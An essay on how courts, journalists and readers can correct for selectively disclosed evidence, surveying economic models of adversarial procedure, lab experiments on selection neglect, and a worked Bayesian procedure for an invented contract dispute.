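*Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* (Froeb and Kobayashi, 1996) analyses an idealised lawsuit in which litigants pay to produce statistical evidence and present part of it to a jury. The jury starts out prejudiced and treats the hand-picked evidence as a random sample. It still reaches the decision it would have reached with full information, as long as both litigants choose to produce evidence.

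Costs can bring this about, as in the following small model. A coin lands heads two-thirds of the time, but the jury does not know that. Each side flips the coin in private, at $1,000 per flip. The plaintiff shows the jury only heads, the defendant shows only tails, and the jury divides $135,000 between them in proportion to the heads and tails it sees. On average, a head takes the plaintiff 1.5 flips and costs $1,500, while a tail takes the defendant three flips and costs $3,000.

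Each side keeps searching until another item would cost more than it brings in. They stop when the plaintiff has shown 20 heads and the defendant 10 tails. One more head would win the plaintiff about $1,450, and one more tail would win the defendant about $2,900. The jury sees two-thirds heads, which is the true proportion. Each side has spent $30,000, but the plaintiff has twice as many items to show because heads were easier to find.

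The parties' choices offset juror prejudice in the same way. If the jurors begin as though they had already seen eight heads, the plaintiff shows only 12 more, the defendant still shows 10 tails, and the jury again ends at two-thirds. A prejudice worth 25 heads is too strong to offset, because the plaintiff then has no reason to show anything. The defendant gives up after eight or nine tails, and the jury ends at about 75%. The result therefore holds only when both sides produce evidence.

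It also matters that both sides pay the same price per flip and have the same amount at stake. If the defendant could flip for $500, heads and tails would cost the same, so the jury would see equal numbers of each and estimate the coin's chance of heads at 50%. The jury would make the same error if the defendant had twice as much at stake, perhaps because other customers were waiting to sue. Demougin and Deffains (2008), in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, find that in criminal trials, adversarial procedure always achieves a given level of justice more cheaply than a procedure in which the state controls all the spending. But the state-controlled procedure may be better, because under adversarial procedure individual wealth limits what each side can investigate, which can lead to large inequalities.

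Searchable email further weakens the cost argument. Once a lawyer can find another embarrassing message in a few seconds, expense doesn't keep either side from adding more, and the number of exhibits depends on page limits and the judge's patience. Froeb and Kobayashi's result fits disputes over expert studies, where each new finding is expensive, better than disputes over chat logs.

### Why hire advocates

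Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, explain why hiring two partisans to investigate both sides of a question may work better than hiring one neutral person. In the model, as Beniers and colleagues describe it, a decision-maker can adopt change A, adopt the opposite change B, or leave things alone. There may be a good reason for A and, separately, a good reason for B. If evidence turns up for only one change, the decision-maker adopts it. If evidence turns up for both or neither, nothing changes. The decision-maker cannot verify how hard anyone searched, so pay can depend only on the decision.

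Suppose that searching for evidence for one cause takes $2,400 in effort and has a 40% chance of finding some. An advocate for A, paid only if A wins, succeeds when the search for A finds evidence and the search for B does not, which happens 24% of the time (0.4 × 0.6). A prize of $10,000 therefore just covers the effort on average. The two advocates together cost $4,800 on average.

Now suppose one person searches for both, again paid only if something changes. Searching for A alone gives a 40% chance of a change. Searching for B as well raises it only to 48%, because the evidence often cancels out. The additional search costs the same $2,400 but adds eight percentage points, so the prize has to rise to $30,000 and the average payment to $14,400. If each search had a 50% chance of success, the additional one would add nothing, so no prize of this kind would persuade anyone to do it.

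Journalists whose editors want a strong story are in a similar position, since a fact that undercuts their best document may leave them without one. Nobody can hide evidence in Beniers and colleagues' version, whereas journalists can and have a reason to do so.

Beniers and colleagues add that the order of searching matters. If both advocates have two periods to search and A's advocate finds something early, B's advocate can at best preserve the status quo, and will stop searching unless the decision-maker pays for that outcome too. Having the advocates search one after the other is cheaper, but it either takes longer or turns up less. Public disputes usually run this way, with an accusation followed by an answer, so readers who make up their minds before the answer have seen only one advocate's work.

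### More competitors

Adding another interested party does not always tell the public more. In 2017 the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica worked out when it does. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026), which builds on their result, describes the condition as necessary and sufficient and calls it "Blackwell-connectedness" after the statistician David Blackwell. In Blackwell's sense, one source is more informative than another if someone with the first could reproduce the second by discarding detail or adding noise. The condition holds if each party, whatever the others disclose, could by itself bring the public to any more informative result that is possible at all. A gap in the evidence then lasts only if no party wants to fill it, and an added party might want to.

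Competing parties reveal more when each can supply any detail the others leave out. Two litigants who both hold the same diary come close to meeting this condition, because either could publish a line the other omitted if the court's confidentiality order allows it. The condition fails when each party can run only its own tests, with errors unrelated to the other's, because neither can then add exactly the detail missing from its rival's result. In some such cases, an additional competitor leaves the public knowing less. Even when the condition holds, a newcomer who wants the same outcome as an existing party may add nothing. In the laboratory study *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment* (2021), two competing senders revealed more than a single sender did, but not everything.

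### Parties against an investigator

Some legal systems rely less on the parties and have the judge investigate. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1997) compares an arbitrator who investigates alone with one who hears from two interested parties. It finds the second, adversarial procedure strictly superior, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties. Improving a party's information brings increasing returns, but improving the arbitrator's does not. The 1998 journal version attributes the advantage to allocating the burden of proof effectively.

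A simple case shows why the burden of proof matters so much. Suppose a claim against a company is equally likely to be true or false. If it is true, the accuser has a 90% chance of holding proof. If it is false, the company has a 30% chance of holding disproof. Each side discloses only evidence that helps it. When neither side discloses anything, the arbitrator should rule for the company, since the accuser would probably have had proof of a true claim. That ruling is wrong only when the claim is true and the accuser lacks proof, which happens in 5% of all cases, so the arbitrator is right 95% of the time. An arbitrator who investigates alone, finding the truth 60% of the time and guessing at random otherwise, is right 80% of the time.

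The arbitrator has to know which party is better informed. An arbitrator who puts the burden of proof on the company instead rules correctly whenever the claim is true, but only 30% of the time when it is false. The average is 65%, which is worse than investigating alone. In disputes over internal documents, the better-informed party can change, because discovery may leave the accuser's lawyers knowing nearly as much as the company.

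Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, treat an adversarial court as comparing the most favourable piece of evidence from each side, and a neutral investigator as averaging a sample. They find that neither method is always better. Suppose each method has ten noisy measurements of the same quantity, with the court taking the midpoint between the highest and lowest and the investigator taking the average of all ten. If the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the midpoint has a standard error of 0.43 and the average has one of 0.32. If the noise is spread evenly over a fixed range one unit wide, the midpoint does better, with a standard error of 0.06 against 0.09 for the average. The extremes are useful when there is a firm limit to how misleading a single observation can be, and people's emails don't seem to have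 such a limit.

### Attacking the other side's evidence

A party can also attack its opponent's evidence without adding any of its own. The American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination the "greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth", though he conceded that a lawyer could use it to make truth look like falsehood. Fluet and Lanzi model cross-examination as a test of whether a witness is withholding information.

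In the main numerical example, a plaintiff looks for a suggestive document, which points to the right answer 70% of the time. Half of all cases also have a decisive document, which settles the matter. A plaintiff who finds a favourable suggestive document and an unfavourable decisive one shows only the suggestive one. If the defendant has found the decisive document, the defendant produces it. Otherwise, the defendant's lawyer questions the plaintiff to persuade the court that evidence is missing.

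The lawyer wants as many plaintiffs as possible to fail this test, honest or not, so they make the questioning harsher until a failure is only just enough to make the court rule against the plaintiff. At that point, the plaintiffs who fail are as likely to be in the right as in the wrong. Ruling against all of them corrects as many errors as it creates, so the questioning itself neither helps nor harms the court's accuracy.

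The harm arises beforehand, because both sides search less and the court ends up with less evidence. Defendants who can rely on questioning search less for counterevidence, and their chance of finding it drops from 50% to 31%. Plaintiffs also search less because they may now lose even with honest evidence, and their chance of finding evidence drops from 86% to 79%.

| Procedure | Honest plaintiffs who fail | Concealing plaintiffs who fail | Correct decisions |
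|---|---|---|---|
| No questioning | – | – | 76.8% |
| Cross-examination only | 44% | 85% | 73.7% |
| Cross-examination and redirect | 5% | 55% | 77.4% |

In redirect examination, the plaintiff's own lawyer asks the follow-up questions that the opponent avoided. A harsh test then no longer helps the cross-examiner, because redirect would repair the damage for many plaintiffs who failed it, so the cross-examiner chooses a test that honest plaintiffs nearly always pass. Fluet and Lanzi conclude that a court should allow both cross-examination and redirect or neither, though the judge's own questions can replace redirect. Allowing both can still reduce accuracy. In another of their examples, where questioning suggests concealment more easily than honesty, the court decides correctly 76.0% of the time with both, compared with 76.8% with no questioning. A court that saw all the evidence would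 decide correctly 85% of the time.

In public disputes, the nearest thing to cross-examination is the complaint that an opponent has cherry-picked a quotation. A company can easily make this complaint whether or not the quotation is fair. If readers accept it as a rebuttal, companies have less reason to look for messages that would rebut the accusation, and accusers have less reason to quote carefully. The accuser can respond by publishing the whole page, and readers can reasonably wait for that before they trust the accuser less.

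### What neither side will show

Opposing parties often share some interests, and both will withhold evidence that threatens those interests. Suppose a carmaker and its battery supplier are suing each other over who should pay $20 million for a series of fires. Both have test results showing that the battery design is dangerous in every car that uses it, and publishing them would lead to a recall costing each company $100 million. The loser would much rather pay the $20 million than publish the results. Milgrom and Roberts's argument fails here because neither party prefers the decision that the full evidence would support.

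The parties may also agree on how to frame the question. Musk runs an AI business, so neither side in *Musk v. OpenAI* had much to gain from documents suggesting that nobody should build such systems. When this happens, adding a party with different interests helps more than adding lawyers to either side.

Yudkowsky worries more generally that real questions often have more than two sides. Suppose that a reader puts a 40% chance on managers having known about a fault, 40% on the fault having been an honest oversight, and 20% on a contractor having secretly changed a part. A particular document would turn up in 90% of cases if the contractor was responsible, and in 10% under each of the other explanations. Seeing it would raise the probability that the contractor was responsible from 20% to 69%. But if the accuser argues that the managers knew and the company argues that it was an oversight,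 the document does not favour either story over the other, so lawyers who consider only those two stories may leave it in the archive.

Competition also doesn't help people who follow only one competitor. In the earlier example of ten flips with seven heads, suppose that one newspaper prints every head and another prints every tail. Both papers are accurate, but a trusting reader of the heads paper would be 99% sure that the coin favours heads, a trusting reader of the tails paper would be 11% sure, and someone who read both would be 94% sure. Jurors have to hear both sides at a trial, but members of the public can choose to follow only one.

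### Splitting the difference

People who hear both sides often settle halfway between them, which feels fair but ignores how each side chose its evidence. Suppose one reporter names three heads and the other names three tails. Taken at face value, the three heads imply an 89% chance that the coin is biased toward heads, and the three tails imply an 11% chance, so the average is 50%. But if the heads reporter has room for only three examples and the tails reporter always names every tail, then the other seven of the ten flips were heads, and the correct probability is 94%.

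| Heads reporter's rule | Tails reporter's rule | Correct probability of a heads bias |
|---|---|---|
| Names three heads at random | Names every tail | 94% |
| Names three heads at random | Names three tails at random | 50% |
| Names every head | Names three tails at random | 6% |

The listener hears the same six results in every row. Averaging gives the right answer only when the two rules mirror each other.

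The same thing can happen with documents. In the earlier archive of 100 messages, a guilty company would have about ten damaging ones and an innocent company about two. The accuser searches the whole archive and publishes the only two damaging messages in it. The company replies with two reassuring messages picked from dozens. Although both sides have published two messages, the accuser's pair favours the company by about 170 to 1, because two is the number expected from an innocent company. The company's pair adds almost nothing, because a guilty company could also have found two reassuring messages.

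The midpoint between the two sides' results also shifts toward whichever side took more measurements to choose from. If one side publishes the highest of 100 measurements and the other the lowest of 10, and the noise follows a bell curve, the highest will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the truth and the lowest about 1.5 below it. The midpoint is then about half a standard deviation too high.

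An audience that averages the two sides' claims also rewards exaggeration. Suppose a company is 30% responsible for an accident and admits it, while its accuser blames it for everything. The audience settles on 65%. If the company had denied all responsibility, the audience would have settled on 50%, so the company does better by denying what it knows to be true.

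## How well people correct for selection

A reader who knows how a party chose its documents can correct for the selection with a few lines of arithmetic. Economists and psychologists have tested whether people do this, mostly by showing students evidence that someone had selected and asking what they then believed. The students usually corrected in the right direction but not far enough, and many gave little thought to the evidence they had not seen.

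### Guessing the colour of an urn

The most detailed test uses the urns described earlier, with lettered balls and a sender who wants the receiver to think the urn is red. Farina and colleagues recruited 414 students at Columbia University and New York University in 2023, and each played 30 rounds as either a sender or a receiver. In every round, the sender saw the urn's colour and N balls drawn from it, and could show the receiver up to K of those balls. Starting from even odds, the receiver then stated a probability that the urn was red.

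Senders earned more when that probability was higher, whatever the true colour, and receivers did best by stating what they believed. Everyone knew N and K. After each round, both players learned the urn's colour and saw which balls the sender could have shown. K was 1 or 3, and N was K, 10 or 50, giving six versions of the game. Each student played only one version, and the results below come from the last 15 rounds, when the players had some practice.

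The last three columns of this table give the correct probability that the urn is red if the sender shows one ball and always picks the best.

| Letter shown | Share in red urn | Share in yellow urn | Only one ball drawn | Best of 10 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 10% | 82% | 60% | 50.1% |
| B | 25% | 20% | 56% | 0.8% | nearly 0 |
| C | 20% | 25% | 44% | nearly 0 | nearly 0 |
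| D | 10% | 45% | 18% | nearly 0 | nearly 0 |

The 50.1% comes from the earlier formula for one damaging document among many. Fifty balls from a yellow urn include at least one A 99.5% of the time, and fifty from a red urn almost always do, so the probability of red is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.995).

When the sender had one ball and showed an A, receivers guessed 82% on average, which is correct. When the sender had fifty balls and showed an A, the average guess was 64%. Receivers lowered their guesses by 18 percentage points, but a fully selective sender would have justified lowering them by 32.

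That comparison is a little harsh on receivers, because some senders were not fully selective. Suppose one sender in six refuses to show an A when the urn is yellow. An A then appears for nearly all red urns and five-sixths of yellow ones, so the correct guess for red is about 55%. To allow for this, Farina and colleagues compared receivers with an ideal guesser who knew how senders in that version of the game had behaved. When senders showed one ball out of fifty, receivers' guesses were still about 10 points too high on average across all letters.

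The same comparison shows how much of the necessary correction receivers made. Farina and colleagues scored each ball in a message from 4 for an A down to 1 for a D, counted a missing ball as 1, and compared guesses about messages with the same average score.

| Balls shown and available | Receivers' cut, compared with no selection | Correct cut, given what senders did | Share of the correction made |
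|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 19 points | 29 points | 64% |
| 1 of 50 | 17 points | 26 points | 66% |
| 3 of 10 | 25 points | 31 points | 80% |
| 3 of 50 | 28 points | 43 points | 65% |

Selection neglect means judging evidence without correcting for how someone chose it, and these receivers showed a partial form of it. Farina and colleagues find that a mixture of two kinds of receiver would produce the pattern, with some taking every message at face value and the others reasoning correctly. For an A picked from fifty balls, the average guess would rise from 55% to 64% if about one receiver in three took the message at face value. The average would be the same if every receiver corrected about two-thirds of the way. The difference matters for warnings about selection, because a warning strong enough for the face-value receivers could make the careful ones overcorrect.

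Receivers also failed to benefit when selection made messages more informative. Theory predicts that messages will be more informative when senders choose three balls from ten than when they have only three to send, and in practice they were. The correlation between an ideal guesser's answers and the urn's colour would have risen from 0.73 to 0.82. The real receivers' correlation went from 0.59 to 0.62, a change small enough to be chance.

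### Senders who would not mislead

Most senders behaved much as theory predicts. In the last 15 rounds, 56% picked the best available balls at least 80% of the time, and 24% always did. But a minority were what Farina and colleagues call "deception averse". They showed their best balls when the urn was red, like everyone else, but held back the good balls when it was yellow and often showed their worst.

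These deception-averse senders made up 9% of the group that could show three balls out of ten, and 17% of the group that could show three out of fifty. They earned less than senders who played as theory predicts, averaging 32 points a round against 60 in the first group and 51 against 65 in the second. Their restraint helped receivers a great deal. In the second group, an ideal receiver's guesses would have had a correlation of 0.90 with the urn's colour when based on these senders' messages, and 0.48 when based on the selective majority's. Because of this minority, senders as a whole revealed more information than theory predicts.

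Some people who leak documents probably have similar scruples and would not release a page they thought was misleading, which is a reason to give a leaker with no stake in the dispute somewhat more credit than a litigant. But at the experiment's rate of $1.20 per 100 points, the scrupulous senders gave up only 17 to 34 cents a round, and the same people might choose differently with a large claim at stake. Lawyers also have a duty to argue for their clients, so readers should not expect them to omit a genuine exhibit that helps their side because it might mislead.

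### Why compulsory disclosure did little

Governments often respond to concealment by requiring disclosure, such as by making restaurants display their hygiene grades. In the urn game, such a rule would require senders to show exactly K balls. When N was 10 or 50, this would have changed almost nothing, because senders were already using between 95% and 100% of their slots and the distortion came from which balls they showed.

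A rule requiring disclosure could change more when senders have no spare balls, because senders who could have shown everything showed only about two-thirds of it. But some of them were withholding a misleading A from a yellow urn, which the rule would force them to show. Farina and colleagues simulated the rule for the game with one ball. The correlation between receivers' guesses and the urn's colour stayed at 0.32 if receivers reacted to each letter as before, and rose to 0.34 if they judged the unselected balls correctly on average.

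Farina and colleagues think it helps more to ask for more evidence, as when an employer requires two letters of recommendation instead of one. They write that their theory and their data both show that this always benefits the receiver. The theory does show this, but the data are less clear. With fifty balls available, the correlation for real receivers fell from 0.23 to 0.15 when the number shown rose from one to three. The drop could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest a benefit. Requiring a litigant with 200,000 emails to attach three exhibits instead of one may help readers just as little.

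Fishman and Hagerty's remedy is to limit which items a sender may choose from. This can also remove information, because a sender who has nothing good to show reveals less when the pool is smaller.

### Reading silence too kindly

A receiver who sees no evidence has to reason only about what the sender is hiding. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested how well people do this in a simple game where a sender could reveal a piece of private information or keep quiet. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was withheld, at least when they did not get repeated feedback. On average, senders correctly predicted how receivers would react, so they had good reason to think that hiding bad news would benefit them.

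*Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) builds on this game. A sender privately receives a number from 1 to 5 and chooses whether to show it to a receiver, who then guesses the number. The sender wants the guess to be high, and the receiver wants it to be accurate. If everyone reasons perfectly, the unraveling described earlier means the receiver should treat a hidden number as a 1. In the experiment, receivers guessed close to 3 when the number was hidden, as they would have without a sender.

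That was too high even though the senders did not behave as theory predicts either. Senders showed 57.2% of all numbers but only 16.5% of the 1s and 2s. If the five numbers came up equally often, nearly four in five hidden numbers were 1s or 2s, and the average hidden number was about 2.

Farina and Leccese then gave the sender two numbers. They expected people to be suspicious of a sender who showed only one, as an investor might be of a firm that sells in Boston and New York but reports only its New York results. In theory, a sender who shows one number and hides the other must be hiding a 1. Senders expected receivers to see this, and to avoid suspicion they showed 1s and 2s twice as often as before, 33.4% of the time. But when Farina and Leccese paid receivers to report their beliefs accurately, those beliefs had hardly changed.

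OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review listed statements to investors among the matters that had not caused Altman's firing, but it did not mention statements to the board. Readers who thought like these receivers would have seen nothing odd in that omission.

Withholding unfavourable facts seems to work outside the laboratory too. Field studies have found sellers doing it with food nutrition and restaurant hygiene, where customers were spending their own money. Experience can reduce the problem. Farina and Leccese cite research on American streetcar companies in the 1890s that found disclosure increased as people learned.

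### Knowing that the other side is missing

Receivers in these games had to work out for themselves that someone was hiding something. In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) instead told people repeatedly that they were reading only one side. In their first experiment, students read short summaries of six legal disputes. One group, the "jurors", read both sides' arguments and voted. The others read either the background alone or the background and one side's arguments, and predicted how many of twenty jurors had voted for the plaintiff.

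The arguments added no facts to the background material, and the missing side's case was easy to guess. In one dispute, a union representative sued a drugstore chain for false arrest after a manager had him handcuffed for talking to staff on the shop floor. Anyone who read that the store had enforced a contract term for the first time could have predicted what both lawyers would say.

Students who read only the plaintiff's side still predicted 12.3 votes for the plaintiff on average, and those who read only the defendant's side predicted 9.5. The gap was larger in a later experiment with 203 students, in which actors delivered four-minute speeches on video. Students who watched only the plaintiff's lawyer predicted 12.6 votes, and those who watched only the defendant's lawyer predicted 7.7. Those who watched both predicted 9.9.

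Students who heard one side were also more confident. Each student gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number. In the video experiment, the range was 7.9 votes wide for students who heard one side and 8.6 for those who heard both, although the one-sided predictions were no more accurate. Brenner and colleagues think that people's confidence depends on how consistent the evidence is, and hearing both sides exposes people to contradictions. A complaint may therefore seem to make sense because the defence has not yet answered it.

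A simple question reduced the bias. In the last experiment, Brenner and colleagues asked half of the students whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had just read. The predictions of people who had read opposite sides differed by 7.1 votes without the question and by 2.7 votes with it. In one dispute, the two groups predicted 15.7 and 5.9 votes for the plaintiff without the question, and 13.9 and 10.1 with it.

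The students who were asked to rate the unseen side rated it only slightly weaker than the side they had read, so the bias probably arose because students who were not asked never thought about it.

The economist Benjamin Enke found something similar with numbers. In the experiments for *What You See Is All There Is* (2020), participants estimated an average from a set of signals, some of which were missing for a predictable reason. Many just averaged the signals they saw. Further tests suggested that many participants never thought of the missing ones, and the mistake was less common when the calculation was easier. Most receivers in the urn game, by contrast, may have corrected at least partly because they had just read about the fifty balls in the rules.

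### When a weak case helps the other side

People sometimes take account of what a speaker failed to produce. In four experiments by McKenzie, Lee and Chen (2002), participants heard the two sides of a dispute one after the other. When they judged the second case to be weak support for its own side, they often became more confident in the first side. This was more likely when the first case was stronger. The researchers suggested that people compare a case with a demanding standard, so a case that falls short counts against the side that made it.

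Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, use the example of a juror who becomes less convinced of a defendant's guilt after the prosecutor calls a single witness with circumstantial evidence. They explain that the listener reasons about why the speaker chose that evidence. A juror who assumes that the prosecutor picked the best evidence available can infer that there was nothing better.

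Suppose prosecutors have strong evidence against 70% of guilty defendants, only a weak witness against 25% and nothing against 5%. For innocent defendants, those figures are 5%, 45% and 50%. Suppose also that prosecutors with strong evidence always have a weak witness too. A weak witness then exists in 95% of guilty cases and 50% of innocent ones, so a juror who learns only that there is such a witness should move from a 50% probability of guilt to about 66%. But the witness is the prosecutor's best evidence in 25% of guilty cases and 45% of innocent ones, so a juror who knows there is nothing stronger should move from 50% to about 36%.

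So the effect can be correct reasoning if the speaker was free to choose what evidence to present and had more than one piece to choose from, but otherwise it is an error. For example, a company that issues a weak statement on the day a story breaks may not have searched its files yet, and readers who lower their opinion of it are treating a hurried reply as the best it could give.

### Believing a partisan at the wrong moment

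Some people discount a biased source even when what it reports goes against its bias. *Audi Alteram Partem* (Montanari and Nunnari, 2019) reports an online experiment with 201 people in the United States. A computer drew one ball from a jar of ten, of which either six or eight were blue and the rest red. Participants could consult a Blue Expert or a Red Expert before guessing the ball's colour. Some experts of each type knew the colour and reported it truthfully. The other Blue Experts always said "blue", and the other Red Experts always said "red".

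A Blue Expert who says "blue" may not know the ball's color, but one who says "red" must be informed, so the ball is certainly red. Participants gave "blue" reports too much weight and "red" reports too little. With six blue balls in the jar and half of the Blue Experts informed, a "blue" report should raise the probability of blue from 60% to 75%, but participants' stated confidence implied about 82%. When only three in ten Blue Experts were informed, the correct probability was 68%, but participants were still at about 80%, so they barely adjusted for the share of experts who were informed.

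When a Blue Expert said "red", participants should have been 100% sure. Their stated confidence implied they were only 70% to 88% sure, depending on the version of the game. In 14% to 32% of cases, they said they would guess blue anyway.

In a document dispute, a party's admission against its own interest is the closest equivalent to a Blue Expert saying "red". The comparison is imperfect because a company may admit something that everyone already knows, as OpenAI did with parts of Brockman's journal. But if readers behave like these participants, they will give too much credit to a company's statements in its own favour and too little to its real concessions. In one version of the experiment, with eight blue balls in the jar and Red Experts more often informed than Blue ones, such errors left participants' guesses 3.4 percentage points less accurate than if they had ignored the experts and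 always said "blue".

The experiment has two weaknesses. Montanari and Nunnari paid participants for correct guesses but not for accurate statements of confidence. Participants also chose which expert to consult, so those who heard from a Blue Expert may have differed from those who did not.

The colours also meant nothing to the participants, so the results can't show whether people trust a source because they are on its side. *Motivated Skepticism*, by Jeanne Hagenbach and Charlotte Saucet, comes closer to answering that question, using disclosure games in which the hidden fact sometimes concerned the reader personally. People were less sceptical of a sender's silence when scepticism would have led to an unwelcome conclusion about themselves, but no more sceptical than usual when it would have led to a flattering one. Similarly, in a lawsuit between two well-known companies, someone who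 admires one of them may be less sceptical of its omissions without being more sceptical than usual of the other's.

### From students to readers of court exhibits

An analyst reading exhibits has more time than these participants and more reason to be careful. Students in the urn game earned about $30 for a 75-minute session, while an analyst can spend a week on a filing, ask a colleague to argue the other side and write down each step. The urn game also had only one sender, whereas a lawsuit has an opponent who can answer. In Brenner and colleagues' experiments, people who heard both sides were at least as accurate as people who heard one, and less confident.

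In other ways, the analyst's task is harder. Farina and colleagues told everyone the values of N and K so that a wrong belief about the size of the pool could not explain the receivers' mistakes. Analysts usually have to guess how many documents a party could have chosen from, such as whether its lawyers searched one folder or the whole company. A wrong guess matters more when the most damaging exhibit is only a little embarrassing than when it is severe. An A is worth 60% if it is the best of ten balls and 50% if it is the best of fifty, so a rough guess about N will do. A B is worth 56% if it is the only ball and 0.8% if it is the best of ten.

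The receivers also knew exactly what an A would mean on its own, but the two sides in a lawsuit will disagree about whether an email counts as an A. An analyst who has to guess the email's grade could correct perfectly for selection and still be wrong.

Litigants give the clearest reason to expect the same bias in professionals. Brenner and colleagues mention that clients who attend a mock trial of their own case are often surprised and dismayed by how strong the other side sounds, even when they knew roughly what it would argue. These clients have a lot at stake, have paid for advice and know they have an opponent. Yet like the students who read one side's arguments, they seem not to have thought through the other side's case until somebody presented it.

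Analysts also get much less feedback than receivers in the urn game, who saw the urn's colour and all the sender's balls after every round. Many of those receivers grew more sceptical as the session went on. In Jin and colleagues' game, receivers were too trusting when they did not get repeated feedback. An analyst who misjudges a quotation from a diary may wait years for a verdict, and the case may be decided on a filing deadline. They will probably never see the rest of the diary, so they can repeat the mistake in the next case without finding out.

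## A procedure for analysts, journalists and forecasters

The procedure below has eight steps and needs no arithmetic beyond multiplying likelihood ratios. Most of the work is finding out how the documents were selected. An analyst who writes down each step of the reasoning can find mistakes when new documents come out, even if no verdict ever settles the question.

### An invented dispute

Company A makes delivery robots, and a smaller firm supplied their navigation software. Company A renewed the supply contract in March, ended it in September and launched its own software. The supplier sued, saying that Company A had planned all along to drop it. In discovery, the supplier's lawyers obtained 100 documents about the renewal and published one, a February memo in which a product manager wrote, "we only need them until ours is ready." Based on what usually happens in such partnerships, a reader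 starts by giving the accusation a 30% chance of being true.

1. State the exact claim. "Company A meant to drop its partner all along" could describe one manager's wish or a decision by the whole management. The reader settles on "the managers who approved the renewal in March had already decided to end the contract within a year." The 30% applies to that sentence.
2. Write down what each side would release if the claim were true, and what it would release if the claim were false. It is best to do this before studying the documents, because afterwards almost anything looks like what one expected. The partner would publish its worst memo in either case. Company A would probably publish the minutes of the meeting that approved the renewal if they showed that it expected to keep the partner.
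3. Estimate the size of the archive and find out who searched it. At a company that had decided to drop its partner, 10% of documents might be as damaging as this memo, against 2% at a company that had not, so the memo has a ratio of 5 at face value. But the partner's lawyers picked it from 100 documents, and by the formula for one damaging document among many, that cuts the ratio to 1.15. The lawyers call the memo an example and the other 99 documents are confidential, so the reader can't count how many are like it.
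4. Read the fullest text. The thread is public because Company A released it. The head of operations replied to the memo that the company would need the partner for at least two more years. If such a reply would follow the memo in 30% of cases when the claim is true and 50% when it is false, its ratio is 0.6.
5. Group documents by source. The partner also cites a slide and a text message that repeat the memo's sentence. Their authors copied it from the memo, so both have a ratio of 1.
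6. Ask what is missing and why. Company A has minutes of its other management meetings that spring, but not of the one that approved the renewal, and it has not explained the gap. If minutes go missing in this way in 15% of cases when the claim is true and 10% when it is false, the ratio is 1.5.
7. Update. Multiplying 1.15, 0.6 and 1.5 gives 1.035, so the odds barely move from 3:7, and the probability goes from 30% to 31%.
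8. Vary the shakiest input and see how far the answer moves.

A reader who took the memo at face value would estimate 68%. The corrected figure is 31%, given that the lawyers picked the memo from 100 documents. If they had picked it from 10, the figure would be 58%. The next table varies one input at a time.

| Input | Values tried | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Documents searched | 1,000 to 10 | 28% to 58% |
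| Ratio for the missing minutes | 1 to 3 | 23% to 47% |
| Ratio for the reply in the thread | 0.4 to 0.8 | 23% to 37% |
| Starting probability | 20% to 40% | 21% to 41% |

The number of documents makes the biggest difference. It is also the easiest input to check, because lawyers often state in their filings how many documents the other side handed over, and a reporter can ask. Nobody can look up the right starting probability. The reader should therefore find out the size of the archive next instead of rereading the memo.

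The answer also depends on how rare such memos are. Suppose managers at both kinds of company write them a tenth as often, in 1% and 0.2% of documents. The ratio at face value is still 5, but the ratio for a memo picked from 100 documents is now 3.5, and the answer is 57%. Someone who has worked in the industry may be able to estimate that rate better than a lawyer.

### Probability and weight

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the probability of a claim from the weight of the evidence behind it. New evidence can raise or lower a probability, but it adds weight either way. Keynes compared an urn known to hold equal numbers of black and white balls with one that holds them in unknown proportions. The chance of drawing a black ball is 50% for both. If someone then draws a black ball and puts it back, the chance stays at 50% for the first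 urn but rises to 67% for the second, assuming every proportion was equally likely beforehand.

The 31% for Company A is like the second urn, because one phone call about the archive could raise it to 58%. Keynes also described weight as a balance between the relevant facts a person knows and the ones they don't. On this definition, a reader's evidence has less weight after they discover that the archive holds 10,000 documents and not 100, even though they have learned something.

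In *The Burdens of Proof* (2016), the legal scholar Dale Nance considers how much evidence a court needs before it can decide a case. Nance assigns most of the responsibility for ensuring there is enough to judges and procedural rules, which should make the parties produce the evidence they can reasonably obtain. Jurors can then focus on which side the evidence favours. Readers of a leak have to decide for themselves whether there is enough evidence to judge.

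An adviser's answer should depend partly on how it will be used. Suppose an investor will sell shares in Company A if the claim is more likely true than false. The range from 28% to 58% includes 50%, so the adviser should give the whole range and explain that the probability depends on the number of documents. An editor who would print "Company A planned this" only at 95% doesn't need to know the number of documents, because the whole range is below 95%. The adviser should give no verdict when the records that would decide the matter exist but no outsider has seen them. Any figure would then mostly repeat the starting probability, and people would quote it as a finding.

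### Journalists

Newsroom codes already cover sources' motives. In the US, the Society of Professional Journalists tells reporters to identify sources clearly so that the public can judge their reliability and motives. It also asks reporters to consider a source's motives before promising anonymity, and to give readers access to source material where appropriate. The Associated Press tells its staff to describe an anonymous source's motive when relevant and, when a story depends on documents, to explain as far as possible how they got them.

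Neither requires the reporter to say how many documents the source could choose from. For Company A, one more sentence would be enough: "The former partner's lawyers chose this memo from 100 documents that Company A gave them, and the other 99 are confidential." The reporter can also ask the lawyers how many of the others are similar. If a lawyer is free to answer but refuses, there are probably few similar documents.

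A number can mislead if it describes the wrong thing. Crowdfund Insider's *Kalshi Odds Surge for Elon Musk in OpenAI Lawsuit* traced the revelations about Brockman to more than 100 unsealed documents, which makes the quoted lines sound like a summary of a large body of evidence. The article did not explain that Musk's lawyers had chosen those lines. It reported OpenAI's complaint about cherry-picking but printed none of the longer text readers would need to judge it.

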